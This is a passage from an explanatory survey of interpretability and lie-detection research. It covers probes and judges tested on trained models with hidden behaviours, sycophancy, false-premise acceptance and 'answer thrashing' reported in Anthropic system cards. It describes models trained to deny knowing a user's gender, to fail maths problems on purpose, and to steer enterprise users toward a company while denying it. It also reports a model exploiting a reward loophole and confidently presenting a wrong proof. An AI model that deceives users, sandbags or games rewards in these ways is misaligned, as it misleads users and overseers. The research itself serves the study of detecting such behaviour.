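Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to train models whose beliefs they could check. They wrote instructions describing a hidden behaviour, collected a model's responses under those instructions, lightly edited the responses, and trained the model to respond the same way without the instructions. This produced 13 trained models of seven types, based on two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters each.

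One organism assumes that the user is female. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it reasons that the user is a woman and chooses the feminine form "contente" for "pleased". When asked directly whether the user is male or female, it reasons that it knows the answer and should deny knowing it, then replies that it has no information about the user's gender. All three steps of the heater example appear in the reasoning text: the model has a conclusion, recognizes a rule against stating it, and gives a false answer to comply.

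The researchers had trained on reasoning like this, so they also looked for the belief in unfamiliar tasks where gender mattered only indirectly. The gender organisms acted on the intended belief in 60% of cases with the older Qwen model and 78% with the newer one. An earlier organism from another group, trained to assume a female user, still assumed a man 23% of the time. Organisms that deliberately fail maths questions in English reasoned about failing on 94% of unfamiliar maths problems.

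Cooney and colleagues then compared four detectors on these organisms and on ordinary models prompted to lie about trivia. They kept only trivia questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The table gives balanced accuracy, with the AUC in brackets where they report it. The figures are medians, except for the judge on instructed lies, which has one figure for each Qwen model.

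| Detector | What it reads | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | Hidden states during the answer | 0.85 (0.91) | 0.52 (0.75) |
| "Did you lie?" probe | Hidden state at the yes or no after that question | 0.81 (0.87) | 0.65 (0.75) |
| Unrelated questions | Yes/no scores on 50 irrelevant follow-up questions | 0.85 (0.93) | 0.50 (0.62) |
| Judge model | The transcript, including reasoning text | 0.95 and 0.97 | 0.82 |

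Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to do better on instructed lies when the model was more capable. The first three did much worse on trained lies. Part of the drop again came from the threshold. The Goldowsky-Dill probe still had an AUC of 0.75 on trained lies, but its threshold, set on ordinary chat responses, made it nearly useless for telling them from honest answers.

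The type of lie also mattered. When the researchers put the gender instructions back into the prompt of an ordinary model, with no extra training, the Goldowsky-Dill probe and the unrelated questions still performed at chance, so training can't explain their failure on this behaviour. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 on the same prompted lies, so its poorer result on the trained versions probably comes from the training.

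Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the judge model has an unfair advantage, because they used the reasoning text to decide which answers were lies. The judge also depends heavily on that text. When models were instructed to lie, it scored at most 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and three Gemma models, which don't write separate reasoning, but up to 0.99 on models that do. A high score for the judge is therefore evidence that the lie is visible in the writing, but it is little evidence about the hidden states.

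### Checking the belief before adding pressure

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on 163,016 transcripts in which a reader can usually tell from the text alone whether the last statement is false, for instance because it contradicts an earlier message. They then tested whether the probes also work on transcripts where this requires knowledge of the model.

The paper's most powerful probe, called axial, is a small transformer that reads six layers and every token of the final exchange. For the largest Qwen model tested, it has about 7.3 million parameters, compared with roughly 25,000 for a set of linear probes. On held-out transcripts similar to the training data, it reached an AUC of 0.998, while the linear probes averaged 0.925.

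In most of the tests on models' beliefs, the researchers append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and fill in the reply themselves. They score the transcript once with "Yes" and once with "No", and take the difference between the two scores. A simpler alternative is the self-report score, which is the model's logit for the reply that admits a falsehood minus its logit for the reply that denies it.

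For the belief test, the researchers asked each model every multiple-choice question ten times and kept only the questions it answered the same way every time. They then added a hint that the answer key marked a different option, and collected answers that followed the hint without mentioning the key. For comparison, they collected answers to the same questions with a hint that matched the model's original choice. This left between 197 and 601 questions per model.

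One question asked how the middle and upper Paleolithic differ. Without a hint, Qwen3.5-397B chose C, a greater variety of stone tools, all ten times. When the hint pointed to D, the model still described C in its reasoning as a strong candidate for the real archaeological answer, but decided to go along with the key. In its stated answer, it argued confidently for D, discussing tools made of bone and antler. This resembles the bronchus case, except that here the researchers had recorded the model's answer without the hint.

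Ten matching answers are good evidence of a stable preference, but not of certainty, since a model that picks the same option 90% of the time has about a 35% chance of picking it ten times in a row. As in the bronchus case, the hint may also have persuaded the model. The follow-up question is therefore whether the model would have given the same answer without the answer key. "Yes" is false even if the hint was persuasive. But the detector may then be picking up the hint's effect on the answer, which would not show that the model still believed C was true.

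In Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, both the axial probe and the self-report score separated false replies from honest ones almost perfectly in these cases. Using a threshold set on the training data, the axial probe caught 53% to 97% of the false replies and flagged at most 7% of the honest ones on every model except the two that use the fewest parameters per token. The linear probes never caught more than 42% of the false replies. These figures come from transcripts with the reasoning text removed. Leaving it in raised the AUCs, but the reasoning mentioned the key in at least 98% of the deceptive cases and only 60% to 74% of the honest ones, so a probe could score higher just by detecting that mention.

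Hollinsworth and colleagues also used the 90 censored questions on five Qwen3.5 models and the much larger Kimi K3. All four of their probe designs had an AUC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, where they scored between 0.61 and 0.80. The self-report score ranged from 0.70 to 0.96 on the Qwen models and was 1.00 on Kimi K3. Thresholds were again less dependable. On Kimi K3, the axial probe detected every false answer, but the linear probes detected only 17% of them.

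The AUCs make these results look like stronger evidence than they are. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled the answers by rating whether they contained falsehoods, and the researchers didn't repeat their belief test on these questions. They used only answers rated above 90 or below 10 out of 100 and left out the remaining 81% to 92%, so the probes were tested only on the clearest cases. The honest answers came from between 2 and 22 questions, depending on the model, so a probe could score well by recognising those questions instead of detecting falsehoods.

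### What a successful detector responds to

A detector can succeed because it detects a gap between the model's knowledge and its statement, because it detects an intention to deceive, or because the lies in the test happen to differ from the honest statements in topic or style. The censored questions don't separate these possibilities well. In one pair of answers to the same question, about Hong Kong's 2019 district council elections, the axial probe did give the more misleading answer a much higher score (−4.84 against −15.93), but a single pair is a weak control for topic.

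A model built by Hollinsworth and colleagues provides a better test. When its instructions identify the user as an enterprise customer, it steers answers about computer chips toward a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so if asked. In tests, it recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 cases for enterprise customers and never for free users. It gives free users the same denials, which are true in their case. With a threshold that flagged about 2% of honest denials, the axial probe flagged 94% of the denials made to enterprise customers and 2% of those made to free users.

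The questions and denials were of the same kind in both conditions, so neither topic nor style can explain most of the difference. Topic may still play a small part, because the probe tended to rank the true denials to free users above honest denials of unrelated goals, with an AUC of 0.75.

The probes did less well on seven organisms from *Did you lie?*. The axial probe's AUC was between 0.90 and 0.94 on four, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender organisms, and 0.63 on the one that fails maths questions. The median AUC over all eight organisms was 0.91 for both the axial probe and the self-report score. The model's scores for "yes" and "no" therefore contain much of what the probe finds, even when the model's stated answer is a denial. But both measurements come after an added question, which may have prompted the judgment.

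The maths organism shows why a detector's misses are hard to interpret. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has a hidden goal when someone asks about it without any lead-up. When they put an example of its deliberate failure earlier in the conversation, the AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They take this to mean that the probe had been working properly. But the example also adds text that contradicts the model's denial, and the probe had been trained on falsehoods of that kind. A second method, in which a trained model answers questions about the organism's hidden states, had reached 0.80 without the example, so the probe had evidently missed some of the available information. Researchers who explain misses by saying that the model didn't believe it was lying need a measure of belief that is independent of the detector, because otherwise no result could count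 against their explanation.

Style is more likely to mislead detectors when they are tested on new kinds of lie. In a lie-detection contest run by the research group EleutherAI, each of five linear probes scored honest statements as more deceptive than lies on at least one unfamiliar dataset. Anthropic tested whether detectors would generalise better if they were trained on lies that models had produced themselves, in 12 settings. According to ZenML's *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors for AI Safety* (2026), a summary of that work, training raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie, but the detectors reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones. The summary attributes the lower scores to surface features specific to each task.

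None of these experiments isolates an intention to deceive. For the dog at the door, Smith and colleagues suggest watching what happens when the owner is plainly sceptical, since an animal that understood the trick would change its approach. A similar test for the heater chatbot would use a customer who mentions having read the recall notice. The chatbot would have little to gain by deceiving this customer, so if it still denied the recall and the detector's reading stayed the same, the detector would probably be responding to the false statement or to the rule.

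A detector may also have nothing to find. Haralambiev reports that a model trained to justify its harmful behaviour to itself may show no signal for probes to detect, even though it behaves much like a model they catch easily. Anthropic points out that a lie detector scores only assertions, so it would not flag the chatbot for avoiding the customer's question by talking about the heater's warranty.

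## Changing the internal signal to see whether the answer changes

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a model's later layers may never use what a probe decodes from the earlier ones. A mechanic can tell how fast an engine is running from its noise, but muffling the noise doesn't slow the engine. If a probe reads Yes while the heater chatbot writes No, the Yes may play no part in producing the answer, in which case it would be odd to call it one side of a conflict. To find out whether it plays a part, researchers have to change the hidden states and see whether the answer changes.

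### What an intervention can show

As a formula, steering is

h′ = h + α·d

Here *h* is the hidden state, *d* the direction and α the strength of the push. For *d*, researchers often take the average hidden state for one group of prompts minus the average for another. They can also remove something, either by silencing a whole component or by taking a direction out of the hidden state:

h′ = h − (h·d)d

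where *d* has length one. In activation patching, they copy a hidden state, or the output of one component, from one run into another, as the researchers behind *Forbidden Facts* did to find the components that suppress "California".

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that the features a probe relies on can differ greatly from those that affect the model's output. It broke down a true/false probe for Gemma 2 9B into features, then ranked them by their importance to the probe and by their effect on the output. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse in image models that count objects. A probe could recover little about the count from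 some middle-layer states, but copying those states between runs changed the model's answer.

If changing the hidden state changes the answer, the model's output depends on that state. But the direction the researchers changed may not represent what they think it does, and a strong push can put the model in a state it would never enter by itself. A negative result is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information in several places, or the researchers may have picked the wrong direction, the wrong layer or too weak a push.

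Almost any large change to a model's hidden states can disturb the model, so researchers compare the direction they are studying with random ones of the same length. Hidden states contain so many numbers that a random direction is nearly always close to perpendicular to the one under study. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), the cosine between them was within about 0.02 of zero, and random steering had no clear effect on how often the model declined to answer. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), however, a random direction lowered the measured behaviour by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. The direction under study moved it by 18 to 34 points relative to the random one, so the random effect doesn't explain that result, but without the control, an effect of 8 points would be very weak evidence that the choice of direction mattered.

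### False claims that models let pass

When asked to describe the features of Tesla's Model S "when it first launched in 2008", DeepSeek-V3.2 pointed out that the car reached customers in 2012. When asked to include the same description in a LaTeX literature review that kept strictly to the user's outline, the model presented the 2008 debut as fact. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, tested eight models on 300 false premises like this one. Each model accepted some of the premises inside a task that it corrected when they were presented alone, from 19% of them for Qwen3.5-Plus to 90% for GPT-5.1.

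These rates are worst cases, because a premise counted if the model accepted it in any of up to ten framings. In a separate test that combined the different kinds of framing, GPT-5.1 fully accepted 30% of the premises. The instruction not to add anything seems to matter most. With a 50-word limit and no such instruction, GPT-5.1 accepted 10% of the premises. When the prompt also said to state the claim as fact without caveats or disclaimers, it accepted 90%. That instruction is close to the shop's rule about the heater, and the difference in rates is good evidence that the wording of the request causes the model to leave the premise uncorrected.

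Chen and colleagues took 134 false premises that Qwen3.5-9B corrected when they were presented alone but accepted when they were part of a task. They measured how unexpected the words of the false claim were under the model's predictions, and how uncertain those predictions were. Both measures correlated strongly between the two conditions (0.96 and 0.90), and the hidden states at the claim were almost identical. But at the last token of the prompt, the hidden states separated clearly in the middle layers. The researchers conclude that the model registers the error in both conditions, and that the task changes which response it selects.

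The evidence that the model registers the error is weaker than it looks. In the example prompts, the instruction to add nothing comes after the false claim. Because the model reads from left to right, its hidden states at the claim cannot reflect that instruction. They would be the same whether the model later suppressed the error or lost track of it. The analysis also has no matching set of true claims, so the hidden states may reflect that the words are unexpected rather than that the claim is false.

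The steering experiment is more informative. Chen and colleagues used 30 separate pairs of prompts to compute a direction, subtracting the average hidden state for claims inside a task from the average for claims alone. Adding this direction at layer 11 raised the share of corrected premises from zero to 58.2%, counting responses that only expressed doubt as corrections. In a smaller test on 20 premises, the learned direction restored ten corrections and a random direction restored two. Adding the learned direction at later layers had less effect, and at layer 31 it restored only one correction in 20. This fits the idea that the response is already determined by then, but hidden states also usually grow through the layers, so adding a vector of fixed size changes them relatively less.

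The direction contains no facts about Tesla, so the model must have been able to supply the corrections itself. But because of how the researchers built the direction, it may just undo the effect of the task, making the model respond as if it had been given the claim without one. That would show that the model had the knowledge, as the test without a task had already shown, but not that a signal meaning "this is false" was active and being overridden by another. Steering also lowered the model's accuracy on a general knowledge and reasoning test from 78% to 61%. On Llama 3.1 8B, which already corrected 39.6% of these premises within a task, steering raised the correction rate by only 14 points.

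### Two documents, two memories

In Assefa and Cho's experiment with contradictory documents, a small Qwen model followed the second of two sources in 51.5% of cases across 200 trials, with each pair of documents shown in both orders. Steering one way along the source-choice direction raised this to 74.7%, and steering the other way lowered it to 32.2%. Steering along a random direction, as a control, left it between 51.0% and 52.3%. Nearly every answer that switched did so in the predicted direction. In a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, the effect was real but tiny, with 28 switches in 960 trials compared with 2 for random steering.

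This is clean causal evidence about choosing a source. The neurons that feed the direction also contributed more strongly when the documents disagreed than when they agreed, so the signal depends on disagreement. It does not depend on truth, and it is clearest around the words of the answer, when the model is already committing to one side. It therefore gives little information about whether the answer the model rejects remains active.

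Assefa and Cho tested the separate signal for disclosure on 109 cases in which the model gave a one-sided answer despite being prompted to report any conflict. Steering made the model acknowledge the conflict in up to 29 of these cases, and combining two directions raised this to 46.

Pham and colleagues looked more closely at how two answers compete, using contradictions they created through training. They trained four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on short biographies of invented people, 1,000 of whom had two biographies that named different universities or employers. For comparison, they trained copies of the models without the contradictions. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, predictions grew steadily more certain in both versions until layer 40. After that, the comparison model's predictions continued to grow more certain, while those of the model trained on contradictions became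 less certain as probability moved to competing answers.

The researchers then copied the output of one late attention layer from the comparison model into the conflicted one. This switched the answer in 21% of cases for GPT2-XL and 59% to 67% for the other three models. For facts about real people and events, the rates fell to between 14% and 43%, perhaps because both answers had appeared in many contexts in the original training data. Copying selected attention heads from several layers worked better than copying a single layer or random heads.

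Pham and colleagues found no set of heads that handled conflicts in general. They suggest that separate circuits retrieve the two facts and that the stronger circuit determines the answer. This is competition in the sense used here, because two incompatible answers both gain probability at the same point. But a model that has read two equally credible biographies should be unsure, and it has no reason to think either answer false. The experiment shows where competition might appear in the heater case, but it doesn't show that a forbidden answer would compete in the same way.

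### Agreeing with a user's mistake

Models often endorse a user's wrong opinion, which is called sycophancy. Sycophancy resembles the heater case more closely, since the model may have worked out the right answer and have some reason not to give it. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave multiple-choice questions to seven models with roughly 7 billion parameters each. They added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" to each question, and the suggested answer was always wrong. The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, though this includes questions they would have got wrong without the added sentence.

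Users who said they were beginners swayed the models about as much as users who said they were experts. If the models had treated the user's opinion as evidence, experts should have swayed them more. This counts somewhat against the explanation that the models had come to believe the user, though they may just be bad at weighing credentials.

To see whether the right answer survives, the researchers converted the hidden state at each layer into scores for the four options, and rescaled them:

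DS(x) = (score of x − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The options' scores are rescaled so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the scores are 2, 5, 8 and 4, for example, the 5 becomes 0.5. In Llama 3.1 8B, neither the right answer nor the user's answer had a clear lead in the first ten layers. Without a user opinion, the right answer then pulled ahead. When the user gave an opinion, the right answer never gained a strong lead, and the user's answer was dominant by about layer 19.

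This differs from what Rana saw with forbidden words, where the natural answer rose in the late layers before the model suppressed it. Despite its title, *When Truth Is Overridden* describes a preference that mostly fails to form, which is evidence against two answers competing near the output. But the rescaling gives the top option a score of 1 however large its lead, so it hides how close the options are. The method also detects only what would affect the choice of letter at that layer, and the model could represent that the user is wrong in some other form.

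The causal test in *When Truth Is Overridden* is inconclusive. Copying a hidden state from a run without the opinion reduced Llama's agreement by 36%, and copying in the opposite direction induced agreement. But the researchers copied the state at layer 32, Llama's last layer. The answer is practically determined by then, so the result provides little evidence about how the model reached it.

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) looked for an internal signal that a statement is false. In twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how differently they responded to true and false statements, then by how differently they responded to a user's right and wrong opinions. The two tests shared no content, but 40% to 87% of the top heads were the same. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised its agreement with false opinions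 from 28% to 81%, but barely changed its accuracy at judging isolated statements, which went from 69% to 70%.

Those heads evidently help the model resist a mistaken user. Pandey's title also claims that the model registers the error when it gives in. But the rankings compare wrong opinions with right ones regardless of how the model replied, and Gemma resisted 72% of the wrong opinions. The signal could be strong in those cases and weak or absent in the other 28%, which would mean the model agreed because it failed to detect the error. Measuring the signal only in cases where the model agreed would help to test this.

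The unchanged accuracy is also puzzling. If the shared heads carried the model's only signal that a statement is false, silencing them should have damaged its judgment of isolated statements. Pandey infers that the heads control deference and not knowledge, but then the knowledge must also be available elsewhere. The comparison is uninformative for Qwen3-8B because its accuracy was 50% before and after, no better than guessing on true-or-false questions.

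Silencing the shared heads had no clear effect in models with 70 billion parameters, but when Pandey removed the corresponding direction from Llama 3.3 70B's hidden states, agreement rose by 27 percentage points. Other heads probably supply the same information when some are silenced, so a negative result from silencing heads is weak evidence that the signal has no effect.

Llama 3.3 also agreed with false opinions in only 3.5% of cases, compared with 39% for Llama 3.1, although the two models share the same original training and most of the same top attention heads. Removing the direction from Llama 3.1 raised agreement by only 10.5 points. Llama 3.3's later training seems to have made it act on a signal that was already there. This is fairly good evidence that detecting an error and correcting the user are separate steps. Chen and colleagues argue the same on weaker grounds.

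It is less clear whether the result extends beyond factual mistakes. For opinions with no right answer, Pandey found that many of the same heads write in a direction nearly perpendicular to the one they use for factual mistakes. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 12B's representations of agreement on facts and on opinions are more unified than Llama 3.1 8B's.

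### When the internal reading changes too

DeepSeek-R1 had to grade a student's solution to a math problem about a 60-mile bike trip. The first stop comes after 20 miles and the second is 15 miles before the end, so the stops are 25 miles apart. The solution gave the right answer but skipped the step that uses the 15 miles. In its reasoning text, the model wrote that the solution never mentioned this distance, then wrote that the student must have used it "internally", and treated the omission as minor. A reader could easily take this for a model suppressing an objection.

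In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) built a set of flawed solutions whose final answers were correct but whose reasoning had missing premises, missing or shuffled steps, or circular arguments. All nine reasoning models they tested could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems. When judging the flawed solutions, GPT-5 marked down only 51.6% of them, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, marked down 83.4%. People scored 74.5% on an easier selection.

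The researchers trained a linear probe on gpt-oss-20b's hidden states at the end of each solution, before the model began its evaluation, using sound solutions that the model accepted and flawed ones that it rejected. The probe was about 89% accurate at its best layer on new examples of these two kinds, but its accuracy fell below 50% on flawed solutions that the model accepted. Every flawed solution had a correct final answer, so the drop separates the flawed solutions that fooled the model from those that didn't.

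One explanation is that the model no longer represented these solutions as flawed, or never had. Another is that the probe had learned to predict the model's verdict instead of whether the solution was flawed. The verdict was always right in the probe's training examples, so they couldn't teach it to distinguish the two, and a probe that predicts the verdict will be wrong whenever the model is. Sun and colleagues partly address this with a second probe, trained on all three kinds of case, but it still performed near chance on the solutions that had fooled the model. If the model had clearly represented these solutions as flawed in a form that a linear probe can read, the second probe should have had a good chance of detecting it.

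They also used probes at ten points during the model's reasoning. For the invalid solutions that the model accepted, the estimated probability that it represented the solution as valid started at about 0.5 and rose above 0.8 just before the verdict. They trained these probes on the same two kinds of case as the first one, so the rise may partly reflect the model settling on a verdict.

Under either explanation, the internal reading ends up agreeing with the verdict. This counts against a lasting conflict, which would require the reading to keep contradicting what the model says. There may have been competition earlier, and the reasoning text may record some of it, but the final verdict is then an error rather than a knowing falsehood.

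A correct final answer makes models more likely to accept a flawed solution. Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that the models had accepted, increased the final answer by one, and copied the hidden states for the wrong number into runs on the original text. Between 52% and 86% of the verdicts flipped, depending on the model, about as many as when they changed the number in the text itself. The models also pointed out flaws in the reasoning much more often. They may have detected the flaws all along but not reported them because the final answer was correct, or the wrong answer may have led them to check the reasoning. The second explanation is somewhat more likely, because the probes found no reliable sign of the flaws beforehand.

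## Models that keep writing an answer they have rejected

Researchers set up the situations described so far in order to study them, but Anthropic came across another kind of conflict while training its own models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the report released with that model, calls it answer thrashing. The model works out one answer, writes another, notices the mistake and then makes it again.

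### Computing 24 and writing 48

In the published example, Opus 4.6 has to find the area S of a triangle. It reaches −½S = −12, which makes S 24, but it writes 48. It redoes the multiplication and gets 24, but again gives 48 as its answer. It comments, "I keep writing 48 by accident." It goes back and forth for some time, partly in capital letters, and suggests that a demon has possessed it. At the end it derives 24 again, then puts 48 in the box for the final answer.

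The right answer is 24, but the model had trained on this problem with an answer key that listed 48. Part of its training was reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward, and 48 earned the higher reward. Anthropic often found thrashing on problems with wrong keys. It did not see distressed episodes like this one when people used the model in an ordinary pilot, and it expects them to be rare outside training.

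Anthropic traced the 48 with an attribution graph, which works backwards from an output to the features that contributed to it. One of these, a "say 48" feature, was already active during the problem statement, before the model had done any arithmetic. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's hidden states in words. For a token in the problem statement, its output described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48.

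The best evidence is the timing. The number 48 was already active while the model was reading the question, so it can't have come from a later miscalculation, and the model had probably memorised it. The oracle's description fits this explanation, but the oracle always produces a description and can produce a plausible one that is wrong. Anthropic traced only this one transcript and does not report suppressing the "say 48" feature to see whether the model then settles on 24. That test would show whether the feature keeps the thrashing going or only starts it.

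### Thrashing without a wrong answer key

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview revised the explanation. This model also thrashed on variable names in code, where there was no mislabelled answer to learn. Anthropic now thinks the more general cause is memorised sequences, of which memorised answers are one kind. People make a similar mistake in January when they know the year has changed but still write the old one, because they have written it hundreds of times.

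Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in about 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training transcripts. That is around 70% less often than for Opus 4.6, whose rate would therefore be roughly 0.03%. When Mythos Preview did thrash, it usually recovered and gave the user the correct answer, though it occasionally gave up and returned something empty, such as a list with no items. The triangle problem, where the model gave the rejected number as its answer, is therefore an extreme case.

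### How it compares with the heater

Answer thrashing supports the first of the three claims in the heater example, that the model reached the right conclusion, better than almost any other evidence. The reasoning text repeats the multiplication that gives 24. In the bronchus case, the answer key might have persuaded the model that C was right, but here the model repeatedly rejects 48 immediately after writing it.

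No rule forbade 24, so the model had no prohibition to register. Reinforcement learning did favour 48 over 24, which in a loose sense penalised the right answer, but a penalty in training changes a model's weights without necessarily teaching it a rule. The feature Anthropic traced in the hidden states promotes 48, and Anthropic found nothing there that resembles a signal marking 24 as not allowed.

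The model had no rule to follow, so a rule can't explain why it wrote 48, but the ending is ambiguous. Shortly before the final answer, the model writes that it will type 48 because its fingers are "possessed". By then it may have given up on writing the right number, much as in "I'll go with C", and the 48 in the box may no longer be a slip. If so, it would count as a knowing falsehood in Hollinsworth and colleagues' sense.

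Competition between two answers fits the published excerpts much better, because 24 mostly appears after an explicit multiplication or a correction, while 48 tends to appear where a final answer is due. A memorised answer seems to compete with a calculated one, as reading a word competes with naming its ink colour in the Stroop task. In the contradictory biographies from the previous section, both conflicting facts were memorised.

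A text that alternates between two answers doesn't prove that both were active at the same moment, though. Anthropic found the internal source of 48 but published no matching measurement for 24. The logit margin between them just before each 48 would help, because different margins could produce the same transcript. If the model gave 48 a probability of 0.6 and 24 a probability of 0.4, the two would be competing almost evenly. If it gave 48 a probability of 0.98, any competition would have ended before the output.

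### Panic, frustration and apology

Anthropic also looked for features linked to emotions in Opus 4.6. A feature for panic and anxiety was active in cases of thrashing. A feature for self-deprecating admissions of error, usually about misspeaking or mistyping, was active in many of these cases, and a feature for frustration was active in some.

None of these features is specific to thrashing. The panic feature was also active in many long stretches of reasoning that expressed no distress. Anthropic estimates that it was meaningfully active in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes. That is about 15 times the rate of thrashing implied by the figures above, so thrashing would account for less than a tenth of those episodes even if the feature was active in every case of it. The frustration feature was also active when the model was stuck on an integral and kept arriving at I = I, though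 it had no second answer to reject.

Anthropic measured Mythos Preview's hidden states along directions that correspond to emotion words and averaged the readings over 40 examples of thrashing. Readings for negative emotions, especially "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged", rose sharply when the model first wrote the wrong word, stayed high while it thrashed, and returned to normal when it recovered. Readings for "safe", "content" and "calm" did the opposite.

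The readings rise and fall with the problem, which makes them better evidence than a feature that is merely active somewhere in a transcript. But an average over 40 examples can hide large differences between them, and Anthropic reports no comparison with ordinary mistakes that the model corrects at the first attempt. That comparison would show whether the pattern depends on repeatedly failing to write the intended word or follows any error.

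Similar readings appear when a model fails for other reasons. In one case, a tool that Mythos Preview needed to answer a simple question returned no output, and the model tried 847 times to get around the problem. The reading for "frustrated" peaked early, while "desperate" rose gradually. "Sorry" rose towards the end, as the model redrafted an apology.

In another case, the model had to prove an inequality that can't be proved. The "desperate" reading rose during the failed attempts and fell when the model settled for proving a trivial special case. Later, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings rose as it confidently presented a wrong proof. The readings therefore seem to follow the model's representation of how well the task is going, which can be wrong. They don't show whether two answers are competing.

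### Indecision in later models

In their sections on behaviour during training, four of Anthropic's later system cards track indecision, which is more common than answer thrashing, but give no rate for answer thrashing itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, includes a transcript in which the model keeps changing its mind about which local network names a program should recognise. The model declares the matter final several times, swears, and reopens it.

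Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) counts a response as showing sustained uncertainty if the model commits to an answer and then changes its mind at least ten times. The share of such responses never exceeded 4% in the measured part of Opus 5's training, but it had exceeded 10% early on for Opus 4.8. On one probability problem, Opus 5 switched 30 times between 1/3 and 2/5, with many outbursts in capitals. At one point it put the odds at "50-50", or perhaps 55 to 45.

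This transcript superficially resembles the triangle problem, but here the model had found two defensible readings of the question and never kept writing an answer it had clearly rejected. If the odds it gave matched its internal probabilities, competition would be close to its maximum, but there would be no gap. A monitor that counts reversals would flag both transcripts, although only the triangle case involves an answer the model has good reason to think false.

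According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), responses with many reversals are three to five times more likely to express distress. The model had the lowest rate of sustained uncertainty of those compared. Anthropic attributes only about 1% of the model's distress to broken or impossible tasks, which would presumably include problems with a wrong answer key. The rest occurred on tasks that were hard or whose answers were hard to check, so difficulty may cause both the reversals and the distress.

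Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, from June, reports that this model was much more prone to outbursts of frustration than Opus 4.8 but did not show Opus 4.8's elevated uncertainty. How much frustration a model expresses is evidently a poor measure of how often it wavers.

### Whether the distress matters

The memorisation fault is the best-supported explanation of why the wrong number appears, but it doesn't settle what the emotional activity means. A slip of the tongue also has a mechanical cause, and the speaker may or may not be upset by it.

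One reading is that the activity matters for the model's welfare. Anthropic is deeply uncertain whether its models have experiences. If they do, answer thrashing is a natural place to look for bad ones, because the angry text, the internal readings and the situation all suggest distress. Anthropic also reports evidence that the emotion directions influence what the model does, rather than only reflecting the emotion in its text. In some cases, Mythos Preview's readings for emotions such as desperation rose before it exploited a loophole to earn its reward.

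However, a state can influence behaviour without being felt, as a thermostat's temperature reading influences a boiler. Anthropic also notes that treating emotional text as a sign of welfare requires the uncertain assumptions that the text reflects the states of whatever might deserve moral consideration, and that those states mean roughly what they would in a human.

Alternatively, the model may represent an emotion concept because the concept suits the text. To continue a passage in which someone keeps making the same infuriating mistake, a language model needs some representation of being infuriated, just as it needs a representation of rain to continue a passage about a storm. Anthropic warns that the emotion directions also respond to the surface meaning of the text and its context. This reading would explain why "sorry" rose as Mythos Preview drafted its apology. It may also explain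 the prominence of "stubborn" and "obstinate", which describe a persistent error at least as well as they describe how making one would feel.

The panic feature's activity in calm transcripts is harder to interpret. It shows that the feature responds to more than panicky words. Someone who takes the welfare reading might see this as a sign of distress the model doesn't express, but the feature may also respond to something more ordinary, such as long and difficult reasoning.

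One could test whether the emotion readings merely suit the text by having a model write a story in which a character thrashes between 24 and 48. If the readings rose and fell as they do when the model itself thrashes, they would be weak evidence about the model's own state. If they rose only when the model itself was failing, that explanation would be much less convincing. Thrashing episodes in which the model never writes anything angry would also be a useful comparison, if enough exist.

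Developers can act before settling the question. Correcting wrong answer keys is worthwhile anyway, and Anthropic argues that if negative emotional states contribute to cheating, that is a reason to address them regardless of welfare. Rewarding calm wording would be a bad remedy because it could remove the evidence without changing the state behind it. In Opus 4.8, frustration and uncertainty declined during training although nothing penalised expressing them in the reasoning text, so Anthropic believes the decline was real.

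### The model's own account

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic interviewed the model in three separate conversations. The model described answer thrashing as perhaps a uniquely plausible source of negative experience. In one conversation, it said that something external to its reasoning overrides its computation. It argued that if there is anything it is like to be the model, then "knowing what's right, being unable to act on it" would be a candidate for a bad experience.

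The instance was arguing about what thrashing would be like, and was probably not recalling an episode. It had presumably learned of thrashing from a description, and Anthropic had shown some instances a draft of the system card, the model's constitution (the document that sets out how it should behave), or both. The argument also relies on a questionable picture of the model. The memorised 48 is external to the written reasoning, but it is stored in the same network that does the arithmetic, so it is unclear why the model should be identified with the arithmetic and not with the memorised answer.

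The comments inside the transcript are closer to the event. "I keep writing 48 by accident" agrees with the attribution graph, but the model didn't need access to its hidden states to write it. The error is visible in the text, where a calculation ending in 24 is followed by a final answer of 48.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models have access to their own internal states. Lindsey added a direction for a concept to a model's hidden states and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Lindsey knew which concept had been added, so he could check the answer. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models at this task, detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time, even with the most favourable settings. This suggests that some reports depend on internal states, but that most such states go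 unreported.

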